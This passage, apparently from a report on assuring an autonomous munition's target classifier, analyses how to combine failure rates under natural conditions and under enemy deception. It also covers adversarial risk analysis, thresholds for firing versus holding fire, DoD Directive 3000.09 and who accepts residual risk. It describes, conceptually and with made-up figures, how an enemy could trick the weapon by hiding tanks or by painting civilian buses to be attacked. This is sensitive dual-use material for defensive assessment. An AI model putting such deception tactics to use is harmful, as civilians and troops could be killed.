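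Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the bad results come from using one calculation both to check an argument's logic and to measure its strength. In their approach, reviewers first look for reasons the argument might be wrong and decide whether it is sound. They calculate confidence only for arguments that pass, so a case with strongly negative evidence about one hazard would be rejected before that step. Multiplying by confidence in the sideclaim also fixes the hazard-list example, because almost no confidence in the list then produces almost no confidence in safety.

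This answers the most absurd examples, but not less extreme ones. If the munition's natural-conditions claim is split into ten claims about different kinds of weather, each with 0.95 confidence, and all 11 claims have equal weight, the weighted figure is 0.93 despite the 0.70 for attack. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such examples contrived. They argue that real arguments divide naturally, and that confidence in each smaller claim would be lower because less evidence supports it. That is probably true of most honest arguments, but a programme that wants a high figure could still divide its claims to get one.

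Their reply also does little to address the lack of input data. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves wrote in 2024 that the absolute values have little significance, and that the purpose is to compare arguments or parts of the same argument. Describing likelihood in words also causes problems. In their 2025 report, they recall that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. They also recall that managers relied on unjustifiably precise risk estimates before the Challenger disaster, despite engineers' concerns about the O-ring seals.

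Newer research tries to make the calculations more informative or less laborious. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses subjective logic, which records belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately. An assessor could then distinguish a 0.70 based on strong but conflicting evidence from a 0.70 based on hardly any. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimate how the extra effort that has discouraged practitioners from using such methods grows with the size of the argument. Their estimates help address the problem of effort but don't show that the methods produce accurate figures.

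Graydon and Holloway suggested checking whether different people who apply the same method to the same argument get similar results. A munition programme could do this cheaply by giving several assessors the same evidence and asking each for the two confidence figures separately. If their figures for the bounded-attacker claim ranged from 0.40 to 0.90, the official should see that range instead of an average of 0.70.

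## Can the two claims be merged into one risk figure?

Analysts can merge the two failure rates into one figure only if they assume how often the enemy will attack. That assumption can change the result more than either test does, and the enemy can make it wrong by attacking more or less often.

### The mixture formula

Let $q$ be the share of the munition's encounters in which an enemy within the attacker bound tries to deceive it. The total failure rate is then a weighted average:

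$$p_{\text{total}}=(1-q)\,p_N+q\,p_A.$$

With limits of 1% on $p_N$ and 40% on $p_A$, the formula gives these limits on the total:

| Share of encounters under attack | From encounters without an attack | From encounters under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% | 0.00% | 1.00% |
| 5% | 0.95% | 2.00% | 2.95% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 20.00% | 20.50% |

Suppose the buyer will accept a total of up to 2%. The total exceeds 2% once $q$ passes about 2.6%, or one encounter in 39. More natural trials would barely help. Even if testers ran 2,995 clean trials and cut the natural limit to 0.1%, the total at $q=5\%$ would still be 2.1%.

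The total also has less statistical confidence than its parts. If each limit comes from a procedure that is wrong at most 5% of the time, the chance that either is wrong is at most 10%, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. To get 95% for the pair, testers could aim for 97.5% on each, which raises the natural test from 299 clean trials to 368. These confidence levels don't cover $q$, which no test measured.

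Some attacks will exceed the bound. If $s$ is their share of encounters, and analysts have no limit on how often they succeed, the cautious assumption is that they always do:

$$p_{\text{total}}\le(1-q-s)\,p_N+q\,p_A+s.$$

With $q$ at 5% and $s$ at 1%, the limit rises from 2.95% to 3.94%. Even if there were no attacks within the bound, an $s$ of just over 1% would raise the limit above 2%. Analysts will find $s$ harder to estimate than $q$, because it includes attacks they haven't thought of.

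The formula also assumes that attacks happen in a typical mix of scenes. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) defines "adversarial risk" in the same way as $p_A$, with the case drawn at random, but an enemy may be able to choose the case too. In the earlier example, analysts could certify only 10% of scenes with snow at dusk, so the ceiling on $p_A$ there was 90%. If all the attacks come in snow at dusk, the total at $q=5\%$ is 5.45%.

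### What a single figure is good for

A merged figure lets a buyer compare options that are better in different ways. In the earlier hardening example, retraining raised the true natural failure rate from 0.1% to 0.5% and cut the rate under attack from 40% to 25%. The two versions have the same total failure rate when $q$ is about 2.6%. If attacks are rarer than that, the original classifier fails less often overall, and if they are more common, the hardened one does. To choose between them, the buyer only has to judge whether $q$ is above or below 2.6%.

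One figure also allows one acceptance threshold, which is convenient for an official who has to put the weapon in a single risk category. Refusing to state $q$ can also hide an assumption about it that writing down the formula would expose. For example, an official who accepts limits of 1% and 40%, but wouldn't tolerate a total above 2%, is in effect assuming that the enemy will attack in fewer than 2.6% of encounters.

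Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) made a similar case for counterterrorism in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defending expected loss as a useful first indicator of risk. They calculated it by multiplying the probability of an attack (threat), the probability that it succeeds (vulnerability) and the harm if it succeeds (consequence). In the munition's formula, $q\,p_A$ is threat times vulnerability. The formula leaves out consequence, so it counts a missed tank and a destroyed civilian truck as one failure each.

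### Cox's critique

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected to this kind of multiplication, which the US Department of Homeland Security was using to set priorities for protecting infrastructure. The formula ignores correlations between its factors, the resulting risks can't be properly added together, and the numbers are subjective and ambiguous. It also gives poor guidance on where to spend money.

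Correlation between $q$ and $p_A$ is a serious problem for the munition. Suppose a printed cover works 80% of the time in favourable light, which occurs in half of all encounters, and never works otherwise. Its average success rate is 40%. If the enemy uses covers in a random 5% of encounters, the covers cause failures in 2% of all encounters. If the enemy still uses covers in 5% of encounters but only in favourable light, they cause failures in 4%. The averages of $q$ and $p_A$ are the same in both cases, so multiplying them gives 2% each time.

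The risks from different attack methods can't be added together because an enemy can switch methods. If covers work 40% of the time and bolt-on panels work 35%, a fix that defeats every cover reduces the failure rate under attack by only five percentage points, because the enemy will use panels instead.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, explain why the probability of an attack, unlike that of an earthquake, can depend on the defender's assessment. An attacker who reads the assessment may avoid the attacks it ranks as most likely, which makes the ranking wrong, or may choose the attack it ranks as most likely to succeed, which makes the ranking come true. A leaked accreditation report on the munition could have the second effect, because the enemy would learn from it that covers are worth trying.

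The best defence also depends on what the enemy can find out before attacking. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either could kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the toll of either to 200,000. If the attacker can't do any research, they would choose B, and heavy protection against B saves 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 for light protection against both. If the attacker can learn in advance whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't, heavy protection against B still saves 540,000, but light protection against both saves 576,000. Light protection is then the better defence, even though the initial success probabilities are the same. A captured munition would give the enemy a similar advantage,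 because enemy engineers could test each cover before any crew relied on it.

Past attacks can also be misleading. Brown and Cox invented these records:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as often as A for both groups, and A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because elite attackers usually chose it. A defender who sees only that row will strengthen the defences against A. If the attackers respond by switching to B, their success rate roughly doubles. Battlefield records of covers and decoys could mislead the munition's analysts in the same way if specialists made most of the covers and ordinary crews built most of the decoys.

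Ezell replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't account for knowledge they don't have, and that a toy example is enough to refute a general claim. They also quoted an evaluation of a DARPA system for predicting political crises. Simple models came close to the system's accuracy targets largely by predicting that current conditions would continue, but a model based only on the past would miss every new outbreak of conflict. An estimate of $q$ based on last month's footage would likewise miss the month in which the enemy starts using covers.

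Brown and Cox are right that $q$ isn't a fixed property of the battlefield, but their examples don't show that every merged figure is useless. The hardening comparison above needs only a rough estimate of $q$, provided analysts also ask how the enemy would respond to each version.

### Modelling the enemy's decision

Cox's alternative is a two-level calculation in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence with the best result. This requires the defender to know what the attacker wants and believes. Adversarial risk analysis replaces that knowledge with probability distributions. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) presents the method as an answer to the shortcomings of both game theory and conventional risk analysis, and cites Cox's criticisms of the latter.

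Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, describe the method for a defender who moves first and an attacker who sees the move:

1. The analyst gives a probability distribution to each thing the defender doesn't know about the attacker, such as goals and beliefs.
2. A computer draws one possible attacker from those distributions and finds that attacker's best response to a given defence.
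3. It repeats this many times. The share of draws in which attack $a$ is the best response to defence $d$ is an estimate of $p(a\mid d)$, the probability of that attack given that defence.
4. The analyst does the same for every defence and recommends the one with the best expected result.

For the munition, this makes $q$ depend on the classifier. Suppose the enemy will fit covers only if they work often enough to justify the trouble. The analysts don't know the enemy's minimum success rate, but think it is equally likely to be anywhere from 20% to 100%. Covers work 40% of the time against the original classifier, so the chance that the enemy uses them is 25%. They work 25% of the time against the hardened version, so the chance falls to 6.25%. The expected failure rates are:

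| Classifier | $q$ fixed at 25% | $q$ depends on the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Hardened | 6.6% | 2.0% |

A fixed $q$ leaves out most of the benefit of hardening, which is that the enemy may decide not to attack. Hardening can deter the enemy only if the enemy knows about it. Brown and Cox make the related point that a defender can sometimes reduce the threat by revealing credible information about countermeasures.

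The 2.0% depends heavily on a guess about the enemy's minimum. If that minimum is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 80%, the expected failure rate is 8.2% for the hardened version and 20.1% for the original. The hardened version is better under both guesses, but neither guess is good enough to show that it meets a 2% limit. Adversarial risk analysis is therefore more useful for choosing between versions than for accepting one.

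An average can also differ from the failure rate in an actual campaign. Here $q=25\%$ is the probability that the enemy adopts covers at all. The original classifier will fail 40% of the time if the enemy fits covers to every vehicle and 0.1% of the time if the enemy uses none, so the munition won't have the average failure rate of 10.1% in either case.

Banks and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes significant effort. The analyst may have to model what the attacker thinks the defender will do, and then what the attacker thinks the defender thinks. They recommend that the analyst stop adding these layers when there is no more information to use. Researchers have applied the method to military problems, including defending against drones and choosing a route through a network where an opponent can set ambushes.

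*Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (August 2026) uses a simpler approach in a military planning model. The adversary has a set probability of observing where the defender has placed assets, and then shifts attacks towards the most exposed locations. The program alternates between improving the placement and updating the attacks until the placement stops changing or ten rounds have passed. A similar adjustment is easy to make for the munition. Suppose the enemy uses covers in 1% of encounters, which gives a total of 1.39%. If there is also a 10% chance that the enemy learns of the weakness and covers every vehicle, the average $q$ becomes 10.9% and the total rises to 5.25%.

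### Deciding without a single value of $q$

The simplest alternative is to set separate thresholds for $p_N$ and $p_A$, roughly as the nuclear and biometric rules described earlier do. Nobody has to predict the enemy's behaviour, and good results in ordinary conditions can't hide weak results under attack. But separate thresholds don't allow any trade-off between the two rates. With thresholds of 1% and 40%, the buyer would accept a classifier with failure rates of 0.9% and 40% but reject one with rates of 1.1% and 5%, even though the rejected classifier has the lower combined failure rate whenever $q$ is above about 0.6%.

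A **range over $q$** shows how much the answer depends on the enemy. If analysts think that $q$ lies between 0% and 10%, the total lies between 1% and 4.9%. The buyer's 2% limit falls inside that range, so the range shows that analysts could disagree about whether the system meets the limit, but it doesn't settle the question. It can also falsely reassure the buyer if its upper end is another guess. *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) warns that probabilities can suggest more precision than the underlying knowledge supports, and the same applies to a range with exact ends.

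**Results by scenario** replace the range with limits for situations that an official can picture. Before the enemy knows about the munition, the limit is 1%. If a fifth of enemy vehicles have covers, it is 8.8%, and if all of them do, 40%. If all of them have covers that the enemy designed using a captured munition, it is 85%. The official could approve the munition for the first situation and suspend it when covers appear. The 2.6% crossover would then be useful as a trigger. If covers are present in 2.6% of encounters, reviewers have a 95% chance of seeing at least one in about 115 encounters, provided they check the footage and can recognise a cover. If the enemy has covered every vehicle, the munition could do a lot of harm in those 115 encounters, although reviewers would notice the covers much sooner.

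Under a **worst-case rule** from game theory, the buyer chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. Since $p_A$ is never smaller than $p_N$, the worst value of $q$ is 100% and the total is $p_A$, so natural reliability has no effect on the choice. The buyer would choose a classifier that fails 5% of the time without an attack and 39% under attack over one with rates of 0.1% and 40%, even though the first makes 50 times as many errors when nobody is attacking. Banks and colleagues object more generally that game theory tends to produce pessimistic and expensive solutions because it assumes the opponent will do the most damaging thing possible.

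Brown and Cox recommend a milder version called robust optimisation, which considers only the attack probabilities that fit what the defender knows, a range they call an uncertainty set. Suppose the buyer can also use the munition with an operator who confirms every target. In this mode it fails in 10% of encounters without an attack, mostly because the radio link drops, and in 15% of those under attack. If $q$ could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, the highest overall failure rate is 4.9% in automatic mode and 10.5% in operator mode, so a buyer following this rule would choose automatic mode. If $q$ could be as high as 50%, the highest rates are 20.5% and 12.5%, and the buyer would choose operator mode. The choice changes when the top of the range passes about 26%.

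For the automatic mode on its own, with limits of 1% and 40%, the accept-or-reject decision depends on the rule:

| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Total of at most 2%, with $q=1\%$ | 1.39% | Accept |
| Total of at most 2%, with $q=5\%$ | 2.95% | Reject |
| Separate thresholds of 1% and 40% | Meets both | Accept |
| Separate thresholds of 1% and 30% | Fails the second | Reject |
| Total of at most 2% for every $q$ from 0% to 10% | Up to 4.9% | Reject |
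| Total of at most 2% in each scenario | 1%, 8.8%, 40% and 85% | Accept only until covers appear |
| Total of at most 2% in the worst case | 40% | Reject |

The same test evidence supports every row. Separate thresholds are probably the best basis for the formal decision, because the programme can test against them and the enemy can't change them. Scenario results should accompany the thresholds, so that the official can see what a 40% ceiling would mean in a war. The merged figure is better reserved for comparing designs.

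### Probabilistic robustness as a middle course

Another way to get a single figure is to replace the worst permitted change with a random one. Probabilistic robustness, which appeared earlier as a training goal, does this. If the random changes come from a stated distribution $\omega$, the probability of a correct answer is

$$R_\omega(x)=\Pr_{\delta\sim\omega}\,[\,f(x+\delta)=y(x)\,].$$

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and Teh, 2018) proposed estimating how often such changes cause a violation, not only whether any of them does. Ordinary sampling would need an enormous number of trials to find very rare violations, so the paper adapted a method that approaches the rare event through a series of less rare ones. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to training, aiming for robustness "to most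 rather than to all perturbations". A probability is easier to use in a risk calculation than a yes-or-no finding that a harmful change exists, which would be "yes" for almost every image classifier.

The result depends on the choice of $\omega$, which assessors rarely know. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, address this with an estimator that they first released in November 2025. Instead of fixing one distribution, they look for the one in a permitted set that makes the model do worst:

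$$R_{\text{NP}}(x)=\inf_{\omega\in\Omega}R_\omega(x).$$

A small neural network is trained to produce a blend of several bell-shaped distributions of changes that causes as many errors as possible. The assessor then draws random changes from this blend and counts how often the classifier is still right. If the set $\Omega$ includes every distribution, the result equals worst-case robustness, because one of those distributions puts all its probability on the most harmful change. With a smaller $\Omega$, the result lies between worst-case robustness and robustness to any one distribution in the set.

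Wang and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with changes of up to 16/255 per colour value. The second column below gives the share of pictures that it still classified correctly, out of those it got right without any change. The last column is an illustration. It puts the matching failure rate into the munition's formula in place of $p_A$, with $p_N=1\%$ and $q=5\%$:

| Kind of change | Still correct | Total for the munition |
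|---|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 97.21% | 1.09% |
| Worst distribution found | 76.29% | 2.14% |
| AutoAttack | 0.00% | 5.95% |

With a 2% limit, the buyer would accept the munition based on the first row and reject it based on either of the other two. The non-parametric estimate clearly improves on assuming uniform noise but is still far from the result of a deliberate attack.

The measured accuracy isn't a guaranteed lower limit on probabilistic robustness either. Adapting the distribution to each picture should do at least as much damage as using a fixed one, since the fixed distribution is still an option. Yet in one comparison the classifier got 84.17% right against the adaptive distribution and 73.25% against the fixed one, so the search had evidently missed more harmful adaptive distributions.

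Wang and colleagues intend their estimator for random disturbances of unknown distribution, such as sensor noise, vibration or an unsophisticated attacker trying changes at random. They don't present it as a substitute for attack testing. It is therefore useful evidence for the natural-conditions claim about the munition. Zhao similarly links worst-case robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to safety.

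The same distinction matters in training. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models and found that adversarial training usually improved robustness to random changes as well, but training aimed at random changes didn't bring the same benefit against attacks.

A distribution over deliberate attacks fits the munition's case more closely. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) replaces the single worst-case attacker with a probability distribution over attacks, which can mix several methods. In some of its experiments, training against such a distribution also protected models from kinds of attack not seen in training. Suppose the munition's analysts assign a 60% probability to covers designed on a public model, which work 20% of the time, 30% to decoys, which work 30% of the time, and 10% to covers designed on a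 captured munition, which work 80% of the time. The average success rate is 29%. This average reasonably summarizes the analysts' uncertainty, but an enemy who has a captured munition will use the third method every time and succeed in 80% of attacks.

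## Is a weapon tricked into firing worse than one tricked into holding fire?

Wrongly firing is usually worse when the weapon searches for targets, because nobody can undo a mistaken strike. When a weapon defends people against an incoming attack, holding fire can be just as deadly. The failure rate under attack, $p_A$, counts both errors alike, so a buyer can't tell from it which error the enemy can cause.

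In an induced engagement, an enemy's deception makes the weapon attack something it should have left alone. In an induced abort, the deception makes it spare a valid target. If the enemy paints a bus so that the munition's classifier takes it for an armoured carrier, the result is an induced engagement. A printed cover that hides a tank causes an induced abort. The harm falls on different people:

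| Who is harmed | Induced engagement | Induced abort |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians | People in or near the vehicle, at once | People the spared vehicle attacks later |
| Friendly forces | Crews whose vehicles the enemy has made look hostile | Troops who expected the munition to destroy the target |
| The mission | Loses a munition, perhaps to a plywood decoy, and perhaps public support | The target survives |
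| People the weapon was meant to protect | Lose some protection if the munition is wasted | Face the full attack |

Safety analysts tend to focus on the middle column. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) uses an invented Navy system in which two robots carry hazardous packages to one person in a crowded town. It classes delivery to the wrong person as a catastrophic mishap. Its list of stakeholders includes civilian and military victims of a mishap, but nobody harmed when a package never arrives. By contrast, Kapusta and colleagues define harm to include damage to mission outcomes, so an abort also counts as harm.

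### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on these errors is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators didn't intend to target. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The directive lists spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, so an error caused by deception still counts as a failure.

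Weapons must complete their engagements within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing. Holding fire is therefore the default, but the directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this doesn't mean never engaging targets. It sets no numerical limit for either wrongly firing or wrongly holding fire. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

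The default helps only if the weapon detects that something is wrong. If a painted bus scores very high as an armoured carrier, the default will not stop the attack. An enemy can also exploit the default by making its tanks look odd so that the weapon aborts, just as it could exploit patch alarms.

A munition that picks its own targets needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. It needs a new review if expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

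The directive may have changed since 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to June 5, which put the deadline in early September. In late July, Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) still called for an update to the definitions. No public report seems to confirm that the Pentagon has issued the updated directive.

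A Senate bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law and make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Such reports would probably undercount cases where a weapon is tricked into holding fire. A strike on a bus leaves a wreck, but operators may never learn that their munition flew past a hidden tank.

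### Always and never

Nuclear weapon designers have long had to meet an "always/never" requirement that a weapon always work when properly ordered and never detonate otherwise. These two demands conflict because a coded lock that stops a thief can also stop an authorised crew that hasn't received the code, and every safety switch is another part that must work for the weapon to detonate.

Nuclear weapon designers prioritize preventing unintended detonation over ensuring that the weapon fires when ordered, when they can't do both. A weaklink, for example, is a component that fails early in a fire, so that the weapon can't detonate by the time the heat can disable its safety switches. The numerical limits on accidental detonation are separate from the reliability requirement, so greater reliability can't make up for a risk of accidental detonation.

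Requirements for conventional fuzes are also stricter about early firing than about duds. The US fuze safety standard, MIL-STD-1316, allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that a fuze will arm or go off before someone deliberately starts the arming sequence. From then until the munition is a safe distance away, the limit on arming is one in a thousand. Separate reliability requirements cover duds and usually allow failure rates in the percent range.

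The munition's buyer could copy the separation but not the numbers. Testing against a one-in-a-million limit would take about three million random trials without a failure, and the result still wouldn't cover deception. Fuze engineers use at least two independent safety features rather than relying on such a test alone. Each feature responds to a different physical condition, such as the acceleration of launch or the spin of a shell. If each fails once in a thousand times, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million times.

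For the munition, a boundary around the permitted attack area could be one such feature, because painting a bus doesn't change its location. The enemy would also have to deceive the navigation system or find a bus inside the boundary.

### Choosing when to fire

Suppose the classifier gives each vehicle a score from 0 to 100, and the munition attacks if the score is above a threshold. One tank scores 96 and one civilian truck scores 15. For every tenth of a vehicle's surface that the enemy covers, it can move the score by 8 points in either direction. Under the attacker bound, the enemy can cover up to half of the surface.

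With the threshold at 50, the enemy can't hide the tank, because covering half of it only lowers its score to 56. But covering half of the truck raises its score to 55, and the munition attacks it. With the threshold at 90, the enemy can't get the munition to attack the truck, but covering a tenth of the tank is enough to prevent an attack on it. Raising the threshold therefore makes it harder to trick the weapon into firing and easier to trick it into holding fire.

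If scores were accurate probabilities, the best threshold would follow from the costs. Let $C_E$ be the cost of a wrongful attack and $C_H$ the cost of wrongly holding fire. Attacking is better on average when the probability that the target is valid exceeds

$$\frac{C_E}{C_E+C_H}.$$

If a wrongful attack is ten times as bad as an abort, the munition should fire only when the probability that the target is valid is above 91%. If a wrongful attack is a third as bad, the threshold falls to 25%.

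Under attack a score isn't a probability, because the enemy has chosen it. The buyer needs measured results instead. Suppose testers alter 100 civilian trucks to look military and cover 100 tanks to hide them. The last three columns give the total cost when an abort costs 1 and a wrongful attack costs 10, 2 or a third:

| Threshold | Trucks attacked | Tanks spared | Cost at 10 | Cost at 2 | Cost at ⅓ |
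|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 320 | 80 | **30** |
| 70 | 12 | 40 | 160 | **64** | 44 |
| 90 | 3 | 75 | **105** | 81 | 76 |

The classifier is the same in every row, yet each threshold is the best choice for one of the three costs.

The best threshold depends just as much on the enemy's aim. With the harm of a wrongful attack still set at 10, the best threshold is 50 if the enemy only wants to save its tanks, because it won't alter any trucks. If the enemy wants the munition to kill civilians, perhaps to turn opinion against the army using it, it will alter only trucks, and the best threshold is 90.

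If the buyer doesn't know the adversary's aim, it can compare the most harmful deception at each threshold. At 50 and 70, this is altering trucks, with an average harm of 3.0 and 1.2 per vehicle. At 90, it is covering tanks, with an average harm of 0.75. A cautious buyer would choose 90 and should then expect many covered tanks. It would also have to decide whether a munition that spares three-quarters of covered tanks is worth buying.

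A higher threshold also affects natural reliability. If 5% of unaltered tanks score below 90 because of fog or trees, and half of all scenes contain a tank, the natural failure rate is at least 2.5%. The munition would have about one chance in 2,000 of passing the 299-trial test. Developers therefore have to finalize the threshold and the rest of the classifier before the acceptance tests.

### Why one robustness score isn't enough

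Let $p_E$ be the share of scenes without a valid target in which the enemy can induce an engagement, and $p_H$ the share of scenes with a valid target in which it can induce an abort. If a fraction $v$ of scenes contain a valid target, then

$$p_A=v\,p_H+(1-v)\,p_E.$$

In a hypothetical example with $v$ at 50%, the enemy can make a cautious version of the munition spare 76% of tanks and attack 4% of trucks, and an aggressive version spare 20% of tanks and attack 60% of trucks. Both versions have a $p_A$ of 40%. If a wrongful attack is ten times as bad as an abort, the aggressive version does more than five times as much harm.

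Official definitions of robustness don't distinguish between wrongly firing and wrongly holding fire. The White House memorandum defines robustness as maintaining "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, and Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 lists "robustness against adversarial inputs" as a single measure. The same list includes precision and recall, which do separate the two errors. For the munition, precision is the share of its attacks that hit valid targets, and recall is the share of valid targets that it attacks. The manual also has testers measure how often a system performs its assigned tasks correctly and how often it performs unintended ones. A programme could report all these measures a second time, for scenes under adversarial attack.

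The score becomes even less informative if the classifier uses finer labels, such as tank, armoured carrier, bus and van. Researchers call an attack targeted if it forces a particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do. An untargeted attack counts as a success if it turns "tank" into "armoured carrier" or "bus" into "van", even though the munition still attacks the tank and still holds fire on the bus.

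Untargeted tests can also miss dangerous errors. Suppose a red team tries to make the classifier mislabel 100 buses, moving on from each bus after the first wrong label. It succeeds with 40, of which 35 are labeled as other civilian vehicles and five as military ones. A team that sought only military labels might have produced them for 15 buses, because it would have kept trying after getting a wrong civilian label such as "van". Counting only the first team's five military labels would therefore understate the danger, while counting all 40 errors would overstate it.

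The bounded-attacker claim should therefore be two claims, each with its own ceiling:

- **Induced engagement:** in scenes without a valid target, an adversary within the stated bound can make the munition attack in at most 5%.
- **Induced abort:** in scenes with a valid target, an adversary within the stated bound can make the munition hold fire in at most 80%.

Each claim may need its own bound on what the attacker can do. Enemy crews can work on their own tanks for weeks, but they would have to get near a friendly vehicle to mark it.

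The split makes some of the analysis easier. For the engagement claim, analysts only have to prove that no permitted change gives a bus a military label, not that it always keeps the label "bus". But each claim needs its own sample. To support the 5% ceiling with 95% statistical confidence, testers need 59 random scenes without a valid target, and must prove for every one that no permitted change induces an attack. If the enemy can induce an attack in 3% of such scenes, the munition meets the ceiling but has at most a 17% chance of passing. A larger test that allows a few failures would be fairer to such a munition.

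### When holding fire isn't safe

Critics of the hold-fire default can point to the Patriot missile defence system, which has made both errors. In February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile because of a software timing error, and the Scud killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Enemy deception did not cause these failures, but they show the harm each error can do.

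If holding fire against a real missile would lead to 28 deaths and a mistaken shot would kill a crew of two, firing leads to fewer expected deaths when the chance of a real missile is above about 7%. This assumes that the interceptor works and that every life counts equally. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an airliner for an attacking fighter and killed all 290 people aboard. If a mistaken shot would kill that many people instead of two, the threshold rises to 91%.

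The Department of Defense's directive makes some allowance for urgency by exempting certain defensive weapons from senior review, including those that protect crewed bases and vehicles from sudden or massed attacks. The exemption applies only if an operator supervises the weapon and can stop it, and only if the weapon targets equipment rather than people. Exempt weapons must still follow the directive's rule on ending engagements.

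The critics are right that an abort can lead to deaths. The ceilings on wrongful firings and wrongful aborts should therefore be set separately for each use, not merged, with a much lower ceiling on aborts for an interceptor than for a munition used against parked tanks. The law of war also treats the two errors differently. Attackers must take feasible precautions to check that a target is military, but no comparable rule obliges them to attack every lawful target.

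An abort also leaves someone else a chance to act. If a munition protecting a patrol can't identify an approaching vehicle, it can alert an operator, who may have time to look at the picture or call in artillery. With a missile seconds from impact, there may be no time for either. Even in the patrol's case, the operator is alerted only if the munition flags the identification as uncertain. A cover that makes the classifier label a tank as a civilian truck with high confidence produces no alert, so testers should count silent aborts separately from those that alert an operator in time to act.

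## Who accepts the remaining risk of attack?

Under US rules, one official accepts a weapon's safety risk and another accepts its cybersecurity risk. Neither is clearly responsible for the risk that an enemy will paint a bus to look like an armoured carrier. Residual risk is the risk that remains after a programme has applied all its chosen safeguards. For the munition, it includes the risk from attacks that succeed within the attacker bound and from every attack beyond it.

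### The safety chain

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out the method for rating safety risk. Programme staff list the hazards, give each one a severity and a probability, and look up the resulting risk level in a matrix. A hazard is Catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. It is Critical if the worst result is a permanent partial disability, three people in hospital or a loss of at least $1 million. Marginal and Negligible cover lesser injuries and losses.

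| Probability (example figures) | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (one in a million to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

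The percentages come from an optional appendix. A programme can define its own, but it has to document them.

The standard leaves the choice of officials to the acquisition rules. The Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020) assigns them as follows:

- **High:** the component acquisition executive, who is the top acquisition official of a military service or agency, or the defense acquisition executive above them.
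- **Serious:** an official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes.
- **Medium and Low:** the programme manager.

The official must accept the risk before people are exposed to the hazard. For High and Serious risks, a representative of the forces that will use the weapon must formally agree first. The parent acquisition instruction changed in April 2026, according to AFACPO's *New DoWI 5000.02 incorporated into Modernization Process Model v26.04.17*, so a programme should check that these assignments still apply.

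### A painted bus in the matrix

Suppose the enemy paints a civilian bus and the munition attacks it. Someone could die, so the hazard is Catastrophic, whether the bus carries one passenger or forty.

The probability is harder. Take the earlier claim that an adversary within the bound can induce an attack in at most 5% of scenes without a valid target. If the enemy alters a share $a$ of the civilian vehicles that the munition meets, the probability of an induced engagement per encounter is at most $0.05\,a$. No test measures $a$, yet it decides who signs:

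| Share of civilian vehicles altered | Limit on probability per encounter | Risk level | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or more | 0.1% or more | High | Component acquisition executive |
| 0.002% to 2% | One in a million to 0.1% | Serious | Program executive officer |
| Below 0.002% | Below one in a million | Medium | Programme manager |

A programme manager who wants to keep the decision only has to argue that the enemy will rarely bother.

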